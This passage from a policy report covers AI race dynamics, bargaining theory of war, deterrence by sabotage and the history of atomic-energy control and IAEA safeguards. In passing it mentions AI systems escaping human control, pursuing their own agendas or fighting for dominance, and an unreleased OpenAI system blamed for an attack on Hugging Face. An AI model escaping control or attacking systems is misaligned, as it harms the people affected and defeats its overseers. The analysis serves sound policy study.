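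Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep their models secret until deployment. Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed and firms hide their models for six months. A firm that secretly races then gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. So between the cutoffs, provided the risk always stays low enough for racing to be a credible response to cheating, pacing survives only if the period of secrecy is short enough.

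When firms have less to fear from a disaster, they need to detect a rival's cheating much sooner for pacing to survive. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can survive a detection delay of about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09.

This conclusion seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information about rivals increases the danger. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, so secrecy protects a firm that cheats. An inspectorate might get most of the benefit by quickly reporting whether each party was within the agreed limits, without revealing how close any party was to a breakthrough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies,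 such as those from METR, could shorten the delay.

The firms' motives still differ from those of states, because in this model a lead makes a firm richer but never lets it eliminate its rival. A government that expected the winner to get a decisive strategic advantage would have more to gain from a few months of secret development, and more to fear from a rival doing the same.

### The argument for winning the race

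Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States must stay ahead because superintelligence will bring complete military dominance. He writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

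Supporters of this view think it matters who wins. In the models above, the winners are mostly interchangeable, but an authoritarian government might use its dominance to abolish elections and make surveillance permanent, while a democracy might leave other societies alone or help them become freer. If the winner's political order could last for centuries, even a moderate difference between these outcomes would justify a considerable risk.

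An agreement might also fail without anyone noticing. In the two-state game with C = 1, a state's expected payoff is 0.08 in an open race and −0.15 if it pauses while its rival cheats. For equally matched states, the agreement is better than an open race unless the chance of successful cheating exceeds about 64%. But a state with an 80% chance of winning an open race should refuse to sign an agreement that gives its rival an equal chance if it thinks the chance of cheating is above about 31%. The leading state has more to lose from a bad agreement, and that state would probably be the United States.

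A lead can also give a country time for safety work, since a country a year ahead could spend six months fixing a dangerous flaw and still finish first. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI development would slow safety work too. Slower development would also delay medical and economic benefits.

### Replies to the argument

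*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premise that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, and argues that this makes racing self-defeating. China would have as much reason to stop an American project as the United States would have to complete it, which could lead to war. A technology able to overpower any army could also overpower the country that built it if its makers lost control. A decisive lead also requires very rapid progress, leaving little time to develop new methods of control.

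They also doubt that a democracy would survive winning the race. The company executives or security officials who controlled the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the public as over China. This weakens the argument from democratic values but doesn't defeat it. Institutions that can investigate and remove officials make a domestic seizure of power less likely, though nobody knows whether they would be strong enough to prevent one.

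Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead over China would not give the United States time to make advanced AI safe. If China could steal American research, the lead would not last. If it couldn't, China would have more reason to attack. China might wait peacefully if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which imperfect verification can be enough. In their example, mutual restraint scores 10 and mutual racing scores 1. The printed table gives 0 for racing alone and 2 for holding back alone, but these two scores must be swapped to match their definition. With the corrected scores, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because they give mutual restraint a very high score.

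Katzke and Futerman's own example also shows when racing could be rational. A government believes there is a 10% chance that its superintelligence would escape human control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it would go ahead. They answer that an agreement could reduce the 20%, so the agreement's value depends on how far the government can trust China to comply.

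Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also challenge the premises. They doubt that a small lead would bring dominance, since competitors could steal or copy models, or sabotage data centres. They argue that slower development would help safety research, because if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems. Being able to use advanced AI for safety work is therefore a reason to develop it at some point, but also to spend longer at each stage.

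The paper sets out its argument in a series of payoff tables. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side scores 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. The paper then lowers the score for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the score for racing alone to 3 because of doubts about dominance. Racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when the benefits of cooperation raise the score for mutual restraint to 5, and the paper leaves open how likely the necessary cooperation is. It presents the tables as illustrations, and the case for restraint depends on an agreement that works.

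### Whether China is racing

The argument for winning also assumes that a rival is racing or soon will be. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources supported the view that China was racing to AGI. They add that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them.

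Those signs count against a secret national crash programme, but they are compatible with a race between companies. A firm that is behind may even publish its models to win users from the leader. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This shows that a major Chinese company has that goal, but not that the state has made it a national priority. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and governments could have changed course since.

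American intentions were clearer. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. From that year's public record, Chinese officials had better reason to think the United States was racing than American officials had to think China was.

In a trust dilemma, a false belief that a rival is racing can start a race. If the United States begins a crash programme because it wrongly thinks China has one, China's best response is to begin one too. But if both governments were sufficiently unconcerned about catastrophe, evidence of Chinese restraint would make little difference, because each would still gain by racing.

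## How a fast shift in power can cause war

A state that expects to lose a race may try to stop its rival by force. It is not obvious why a rational government would do this, because war is destructive. Two governments that could foresee roughly how a war would end should prefer to agree on a similar outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what prevents such an agreement.

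### The bargain both sides should prefer

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. With even odds of victory, each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 leaves both at least as well off as war would. Fearon shows that such a range exists whenever there is a true probability of victory, neither government is risk-seeking, and they can divide the prize finely. Few prizes are truly indivisible, he argues, because states can compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska.

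The bargain can still fail if one side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to hide or exaggerate it. If each state thinks its chance of winning is above 60%, each expects more than 50 from war, and no split satisfies both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and Japan might have spoiled its plan for winning by explaining it.

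Inspectors who reported on each side's AI capabilities could reduce disagreements of this kind. They would help less with a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after growing stronger. This can happen even when the two governments know everything about each other.

### A promise the stronger state won't keep

Suppose one of the two states is about to make a breakthrough in AI that will cut the other's odds of victory from 50% to 10%. After the breakthrough, the declining state could expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting, so the rising state could leave it with nothing. Both would accept a deal that guaranteed the declining state a share between 40 and 60. The rising state would promise 50 today, but it cannot guarantee that it will keep the promise once it is stronger. The declining state therefore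 does better to fight now, and each side expects 40 from the war when both could have had 50.

As Fearon puts it, the declining state in this example fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon claims only that this made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

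The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the prize pays 10 a year, and each state values next year's income at 90% of this year's, which makes the whole stream worth 100. The rising state can offer at most 10 before a breakthrough that is a year away, and 10 is not enough to dissuade a rival that expects 40 from war. In Fearon's model, a one-off shift in power makes war rational for the declining state if

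δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's odds of winning a war before and after the shift, δ is the weight on next year's income, and c is the declining state's cost of war, measured in years of income. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the declining state will fight if a single shift is about to cut its own odds from 50% to below roughly 43%. But if its odds fell by five points a year for eight years, they would reach 10% without a war. The rising state could keep the peace by giving the declining state 85% of the first year's income and a little less each year after that.

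Powell (2006) traces several other commitment problems, including those that come from first-strike advantages, to large and rapid shifts in power. An intelligence explosion could cause an extreme shift of this kind. However, some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with the theory. Fearon points out in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, so even bitter enemies sometimes find terms they can rely on.

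### What a central body could add

In Fearon's model, no third party can guarantee the states' agreements. A central body might partly make up for this by limiting the speed of AI development. If it kept the yearly change in the odds small, the rising state would have enough to compensate its rival, as in the eight-year example.

Paying benefits early can fail, though it sounds simpler. Suppose the rising state hands over 50 of the original 100 before its breakthrough. The declining state can keep that 50 and still fight for the rest, which would gain it another 15 on average. The payment would have to reach 80 to remove this temptation, but the rising state would rather fight for an expected 40 than keep 20. A central body could solve this problem by holding the 50 and releasing it after the breakthrough only if the declining state had kept the peace.

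The early benefit could also be the technology itself, so that the odds shift less. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A power that gained territory was expected to let the others make gains too.

Shared control would go further. If neither state could use the most capable systems without the other's consent, a breakthrough would not change the odds, and each state could defend its own share.

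None of these arrangements is likely to survive once one side is dominant. A state that could defeat all the others could also expel the inspectors, seize the body's funds and ignore its rulings. Shared control would end if one member copied the model's weights and ran them in its own data centres. The body would then depend on the dominant state's goodwill, which is what the declining state doubted. To solve the commitment problem, a body has to stop any member from becoming dominant or be strong enough to defeat one that does. If it relies on strength, its members have to trust the body instead of each other.

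### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

The worked example assumes that a breakthrough in AI could leave a great power with a 10% chance of winning a war. Fearon himself doubts that this could happen to a state with nuclear weapons. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published with the RAND Corporation, he argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This is why nobody can safely invade North Korea, although it has only 7% of the population of the United States.

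To escape this threat, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed virtually all its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, the plan would work only 37% of the time. The other side could make the strike harder by adding decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. A missile shield would be no more dependable, because it would encourage rivals to deliver their weapons by other means.

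Fearon allows for some exceptions. An AI system that could control the minds of a country's leaders would defeat these precautions, although he suspects there would then be worse things to worry about than nuclear weapons. AGI might also help a state seize limited territory. For example, it might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. And if AI made existing nuclear forces more vulnerable, efforts to protect them could start a dangerous arms race.

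If he is right, a state that won the race still could not dictate terms to a nuclear rival on matters the rival considers vital. That would weaken the case for racing and the case for attacking the leader. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, argues that if AGI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it would gravely threaten international security whichever side won the race.

Fearon remarks that nobody can usefully define something as far beyond human understanding as superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a good reason not to dismiss superintelligence, but it doesn't show how a superintelligent system would find every hidden warhead. Their objection also matters less for loss of human control,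 the danger that worries them most, because Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own agendas.

### How a race could still lead to war

Governments act on what they believe about AI, and those beliefs may be wrong. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller argues that the risk of a preventive attack depends more on leaders' expectations about AGI than on how close AGI is.

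Suppose a state expects half of a prize worth 100 if its nuclear deterrent survives a rival's breakthrough, and nothing if it doesn't. If war would bring losses of 10, fighting now is the better choice when the state thinks its deterrent has more than a 20% chance of failing. With losses of 40, the threshold rises to 80%, and with losses of 50 or more, fighting is never the better choice. The losses from nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost any prize, which makes a deliberate preventive war between nuclear powers unlikely.

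Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that either the United States or China would start a war. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine them risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

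A race could also make a crisis harder to control. Automated weapons could leave people less time to decide, and a weaker state might delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI, a step for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. A state that feared losing its deterrent, even mistakenly, could be quick to fire. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be especially dangerous.

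A central body could correct some mistaken beliefs about who was ahead. It could slow a crisis only if states also agreed to keep people in charge of their weapons, and inspectors of data centres might have no access to military command systems.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

The main alternative to a central body is deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of it called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. States would not have to trust a rival's promise about how it would behave once dominant, because they would stop it from becoming dominant.

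The threat has to be believable, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author had already criticised the idea with two colleagues at RAND, argues that it isn't. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A government might wait for certainty and act too late, or act early and bomb an ordinary commercial data centre. The victim might also mistake limited sabotage for the start of a wider attack and retaliate.

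Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated the danger of escalation. They want states to make its steps clear in advance and to build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would set the threshold between ordinary uses of AI and destabilising projects, especially those in which AI systems take over AI research. Spies would find it hard to tell when a project had crossed that line, because the change from AI assistance to automated research may be gradual.

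An international agreement could make it clearer what would provoke an attack. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a coalition's threat to use force against a state that has violated well-defined safety standards. With inspectors to confirm violations, a state would know in advance how to avoid being attacked. Sabotage would then be a last resort for enforcing the agreement, though the coalition would still need the means to carry it out.

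*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain by striking first. But data centres that can survive sabotage also make it harder for anyone to halt a reckless project by force, so the strategy, if it succeeded, would weaken the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe.

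### A treaty against war

In *Optimising Peace Through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022), Elias Carayannis and John Draper propose that states formally end their existing wars and renounce future ones before anyone builds superintelligence. They fear that a state could use a militarised superintelligence to conquer the world, or that the superintelligence might fight for its own dominance.

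Such a treaty might make an attack politically harder, but the United Nations Charter already forbids aggressive war, and a state that had become dominant could break the new promise as easily as the old one. In the bargaining example, the declining state would also give up its only leverage, the option of fighting while its odds are still even. The rising state could then take the whole prize without breaking the treaty, because its rival would have nothing left to threaten it with. The treaty would therefore need to guarantee the weaker side a share, or limit how far the odds could shift.

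## The failed attempt to put atomic energy under one authority, 1944–1952

The closest precedent for a central body is the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under a single international authority. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was developing its own. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the episode for lessons about AI and other new technologies. It relies mostly on the work of earlier historians, who wrote much more about American decisions than about Soviet ones.

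### From Bohr to the United Nations

In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin negotiations on international control. He foresaw an arms race and wanted a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but he did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing weapons. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. Bohr believed he had persuaded Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came away suspecting that Bohr might be a security risk.

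In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They proposed to share the science with everyone, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and let an international organisation carry out inspections. In November 1945 Bush expanded this into a plan with stages. A United Nations agency would first spread basic science. Inspections would follow, along with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and factories. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

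Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a version of Bush's plan after finding that the bomb gave him little leverage over Soviet diplomats. At a conference in Moscow that December, Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946.

### Why inspection alone would not work

Byrnes then appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose. The committee handed the task to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal electricity agency. One of them, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, taught the others the science and wrote much of what became the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

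In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) describe looking for a good inspection system, then unanimously rejecting inspection as the only safeguard. Their main reason was political. If governments could each develop atomic energy and had only promised not to use it for bombs, they would remain rivals, and a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too. The consultants thought that no inspectors, however skilled, could cope with that pressure. Peaceful and military work are also nearly identical for much of their course, which made the rivalry more dangerous. A reactor built for power can also make plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge its owners' intentions.

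Inspection also faced severe practical difficulties. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists and perhaps students. Few talented engineers would want a job looking for evidence of bad faith. Those who took it would fall behind the field and be unable to search for factories that worked on principles they had never heard of.

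### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every step that could lead to a bomb. No government or company could lawfully do the same work, whatever its purpose. If a government opened a uranium mine, other countries would not have to prove that it wanted weapons, because the mine itself would be a violation. The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction.

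The Authority would have a monopoly on:

- finding, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enriching uranium
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

Governments and companies could use radioactive materials in medicine and industry, and could operate research and power reactors under licence. The Authority would lease them fuel, and its engineers would inspect the reactors while giving technical advice. If it suspected a secret plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it might ask the International Court to request access.

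A breakout is a party's rapid move, secret or open, past the limits of an agreement. The consultants wanted clear warning of any breakout, early enough for other countries to act. The response window is the time between detecting a breakout and the point at which it is too late to respond. The consultants thought a country that diverted the fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

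This estimate depended on "denaturing" the fuel, which meant mixing in another form of the same element to make it useless as an explosive. Newspapers and scientists soon questioned the idea. A Department of State press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), records that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had called together a group of the project's leading scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that denaturing was always speculative and that later history has not supported it. Without denaturing, the fuel in the supposedly safe reactors would have been much closer to being usable in a bomb, and the response window would have been much shorter.

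The Authority would spread its plants among countries, so that no country would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. But each host country could then seize a plant able to make bomb material. The consultants left the details of the Authority's accountability to later negotiations. They also did not say whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or given to the United Nations, an omission Zaidi and Dafoe think was probably deliberate.

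Acheson's committee explained in its covering letter that the United States could release its secrets gradually. Governments would first get enough information to debate the plan, which might save a capable country up to a year of a five-year weapons programme. Most of the remaining science would follow once the Authority existed, then industrial know-how, and finally the design of the bomb. The United States could keep making bombs until a date that the plan did not set.

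### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal, and allowed him to reshape it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. The plan he presented to the Commission on 14 June 1946 kept the Authority they had proposed but promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto such punishment.

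Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The United States would not have to reveal anything comparable at that point, so it could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process with little loss. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. They also report that Baruch left mining and refining to private industry, although Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, writes that Baruch's plan gave the Authority ownership of all uranium mines. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, Baruch weakened the consultants' best idea, because a mine outside the Authority would no longer prove a violation.

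Acheson, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the dispute over the veto was pointless. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whether or not the Security Council approved. This argument is persuasive for an open and serious violation. The veto would have mattered more to the Soviet Union in a smaller or disputed case, because the United States and its allies dominated the Council and without it could have voted to punish the Soviets. Baruch had stressed the issue so heavily in public that he had little room to compromise.

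The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal on 19 June. It reversed the order, so that disarmament would come first.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | Run by the Authority | Run by the Authority, with the status of mines disputed | Left to governments, with weapons banned |
| Early steps | Sharing information, then control of raw materials | Survey of Soviet resources | Ban on atomic weapons |
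| American bombs | Production ends at a date left open | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | Other countries decide how to respond | Swift, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Gromyko also proposed two committees under the Security Council, one to organise the exchange of information and the other to see that countries kept the agreement. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building any.

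On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Commission stopped work that year, which *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) treats as its end, but the General Assembly did not dissolve it until January 1952. Its successor, the International Atomic Energy Agency, began in 1957 without the power to take over national programmes. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

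### Why the negotiations failed

Neither side could credibly promise to carry out the later stages of the plan, a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. The United States might have kept its bombs after a survey of Soviet mines and factories. If it had destroyed its bombs before the survey, the Soviet Union might have gone on building its own in secret. Wallace argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

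Inspections also carried a military risk for the Soviet Union. American planners struggled to choose targets there because they knew so little about the country, and inspectors could have told them where the atomic plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information without looking like a threat to the Soviet Union's survival. If they are right, a fairer order of steps would have helped but would not have been enough.

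Another explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. After August 1945 he committed himself fully to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But he added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either, so American policy may have contributed to Stalin's refusal. Williams exaggerates Soviet progress in writing that Stalin was close to having a bomb. In 1946 Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor.

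Secrecy made the Americans overconfident about how long their atomic monopoly would last. From November 1945 Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took about four. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so outsiders could not challenge his reasoning. Bush and Conant had made a much better forecast, but secrecy rules kept them from pressing it. Truman accepted Groves's view, and Baruch's team thought that if the talks failed, the United States would still dominate atomic weapons for decades. They therefore saw much less value in an agreement than they would have if they had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949.

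In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been stealing atomic secrets, and American support for international control fell. Historians disagree about how much espionage affected policy. Katherine Sibley argues that it damaged American trust in the Soviet Union, while Gregg Herken thinks it had less influence.

Domestic politics also hindered the international plan. Congress was deciding at the same time whether the military or civilians should run atomic energy at home, and scientists who might have examined the plan spent their time lobbying on the domestic bill. Byrnes had angered powerful senators by leaving them out of his early diplomacy. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress and soon regretted the choice.

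By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating partly for show. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame for failure, and most historians think Soviet leaders never expected the United States to accept Gromyko's plan. Baruch's intentions are less clear. Shane Maddock suggests that he designed his plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe report that his team may instead have considered it the most the United States could safely offer. In either case he had little reason to compromise. He said of the bomb, "After all, we've got it and they haven't" (quoted in Williams).

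### Whether any version could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations had more than enough causes of failure, and that clearer or better-informed policy would probably not have saved them. They say success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, equal military power on both sides, or leaders far more worried about an arms race. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

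Success seems slightly more plausible in Summerscales's account, which describes the Soviets as cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but immediately hostile to Baruch's version. If that is right, Baruch's changes were important, although interest in a report doesn't show that Stalin would have let the Authority take over his mines. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, considers Baruch's plan unlikely to have succeeded. Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why the effort failed, but he also criticised the United States for relying on UN forums instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

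Historians also disagree about whether another president would have done better. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt would probably have handled atomic policy differently if he had lived. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman was more inclined to cooperate when he took office than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

Bohr had suggested approaching Stalin before the bomb was used, but nobody tried it. Stalin sped up his programme after Hiroshima, so an earlier offer might have reached him when he was less committed to it. But he already had spies in the American project, and might have taken the offer as a sign that the bomb was worth having.

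Some Americans wanted to impose control by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The United States had the motive for preventive war that Fearon's theory describes, because its monopoly could not last. It did not attack, partly because the public was tired of war and the military had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. Groves's forecast of a long monopoly may also have helped prevent an attack, because leaders who believed it saw less need to act quickly.

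### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

Some of the lessons drawn from this episode follow directly from the record. A radical plan can become official policy, as this one did, and support for such a plan can disappear quickly. In 1945, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, demanded political reform in the Soviet Union as a condition of cooperation, then dropped the demand within about two months.

The harm done by secrecy is also well documented. In January 1946 American planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 bombs, but the United States had only about seven even at the end of that year. Truman himself was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were.

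The record of technical experts is more mixed than Zaidi and Dafoe's advice to give them a central role suggests. Scientists predicted the Soviet bomb much more accurately than Groves did, and the committee could not have written its plan without Oppenheimer. But Oppenheimer also persuaded the committee to rely on denaturing.

Other lessons are conjecture from a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that a frightening new technology and a sense of international crisis make radical proposals more acceptable. Both were present in 1946, so the case can't show whether either would be enough alone. They also suggest seeking support from officials about to leave office, citing Stimson and Byrnes. That is a guess about two men's motives, and Byrnes also wanted to keep atomic policy inside his department. Their judgement that better policymaking would not have saved the plan depends on how Stalin would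 have responded to a better offer, which the surviving evidence cannot settle.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they recommend studying how decisions were made along the way and give the final failure less weight.

Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between atomic energy and AI, most of which make AI look harder to control. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early atomic programmes. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious level at which more capable AI stops being useful. Checking compliance is probably harder for AI, and no AI disaster has yet affected public opinion as much as Hiroshima did. In 2021 they also described AI as much less secret than the bomb had been. That contrast is weaker now that companies have not released some of their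 most capable systems, including the one OpenAI mainly blamed for the attack on Hugging Face.

The consultants' plan also needed a scarce input that the Authority could control. In 1946 experts believed that good uranium ore was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it, and Summerscales writes that controlling the mines was no longer workable. An AI authority modelled on the plan would need a similarly scarce input, and its founders could be just as wrong about how long it would stay scarce.

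## What nuclear inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1957 with the task of checking that governments did not make bombs with the nuclear plants they owned and ran. The American consultants of 1946 had thought this was too much for inspectors. The agency's record is the longest test of what international inspectors can achieve when someone else controls the technology.

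### The treaty's bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and must accept safeguards, meaning the accounting, inspections and monitoring that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all members may share in peaceful nuclear technology. A member can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

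The treaty relies on a separate body, the IAEA, for inspections. Each member without nuclear weapons signs its own agreement with the agency, covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A member may take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty doesn't ban, such as fuelling submarines, but it has to make an arrangement with the agency first. The agency also inspects particular plants in India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty.

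The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept inspections. Each has volunteered some of its civilian plants, and the IAEA chooses which of these to inspect. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the five volunteered plants partly to address concern that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

### From declaration to referral

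Safeguards begin when a government tells the agency what nuclear material it has and describes the design of each plant. Until 1992, a government only had to describe a new plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The agency now asks for the design as soon as the government decides to build.

The next step is accounting, which works much as it does in a bank:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

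The difference between the amount of nuclear material recorded and the amount measured should be zero in a store of intact fuel rods, but it almost never is in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because no measurement is exact. If a plant processes 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, 10 kg could disappear without clearly showing up in the records, and 8 kg may be enough for a bomb.

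Inspectors visit plants to count, weigh and sample nuclear material, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. A government could try to deceive them by forging records, replacing real fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant for the inspection. Inspectors rarely have time to check everything. If a store holds 100 fuel assemblies and five are dummies, checking ten at random gives about a 42% chance of finding at least one, and checking fifty gives about a 97% chance.

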